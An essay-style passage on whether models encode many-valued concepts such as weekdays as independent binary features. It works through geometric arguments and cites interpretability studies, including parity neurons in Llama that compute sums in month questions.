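Weekdays, animals and other concepts with many values can always be labelled with binary features, because enough plus and minus signs will give every value its own pattern. Someone who believes in binary features can therefore describe a weekday or an animal as a bundle of them. But many such labellings are possible. Three signs make eight patterns, and there are 40,320 ways to give each of the seven days a different one. Even if we ignore the order of the features and which side of each feature gets the plus, 840 different codes remain.

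The claim becomes testable if the features must contribute independently. Four days that share one sign and take all four combinations of the other two must then form a parallelogram, and any code that uses seven of the eight patterns contains four such days. Seven days evenly spaced on a circle can't form a parallelogram, because a parallelogram with its corners on a circle is a rectangle, which would require two of the days to be directly opposite each other. The corners of a regular simplex can't form one either, because no four of them lie in one plane. So neither arrangement is compatible with three independent binary features under any code.

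Nava and Wyart's tree gives a smaller example. Suppose we code bird, fish, flower and tree with one sign for animal or plant, and another that is plus for birds and flowers and minus for fish and trees. This coding has the same two-by-two form as the grid for *man*, *woman*, *boy* and *girl*, but in their theory the line from fish to birds is perpendicular to the line from trees to flowers. The interaction vector w is therefore as long as the direction for the second feature, so the "bird or flower" feature doesn't have the same effect for animals as for plants.

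One can always make the reply fit the data by allowing interactions between features, or by using one feature per value, such as "Monday or not". Seven such features fit any seven vectors perfectly. If they could combine freely, they would have 128 combinations, but only seven ever occur. The nonsense categories also came out perpendicular after whitening, which shows that invented groupings can fit as well as real ones.

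A successful recoding therefore needs evidence that the model uses those contrasts rather than another set. In the weekday code above, changing the first sign turns Tuesday into Sunday, Wednesday into Saturday and Thursday into Friday. A single fixed vector that made all three changes without affecting the other two signs would be evidence for the code. Engels and colleagues moved each day by an angle, which needs a different vector for each starting day.

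The best candidate for a binary contrast that a model uses with calendar words comes from Feucht and colleagues' work on addition. A feature that repeats every two units has only two values on whole numbers, one for even and one for odd. Llama's hidden states contain such a feature for the sum when it answers questions about months, and 28 neurons at layer 18 compute the sum's periodic features. When Feucht and colleagues set these features to match a different sum, the answer changed accordingly, though this took ten times the features' normal strength. They set several periods at once, so the effect of odd and even alone is unknown. Being odd or even is also a property of the sum, such as 14, and a componential analysis of *August* or *February* would be unlikely to include it.
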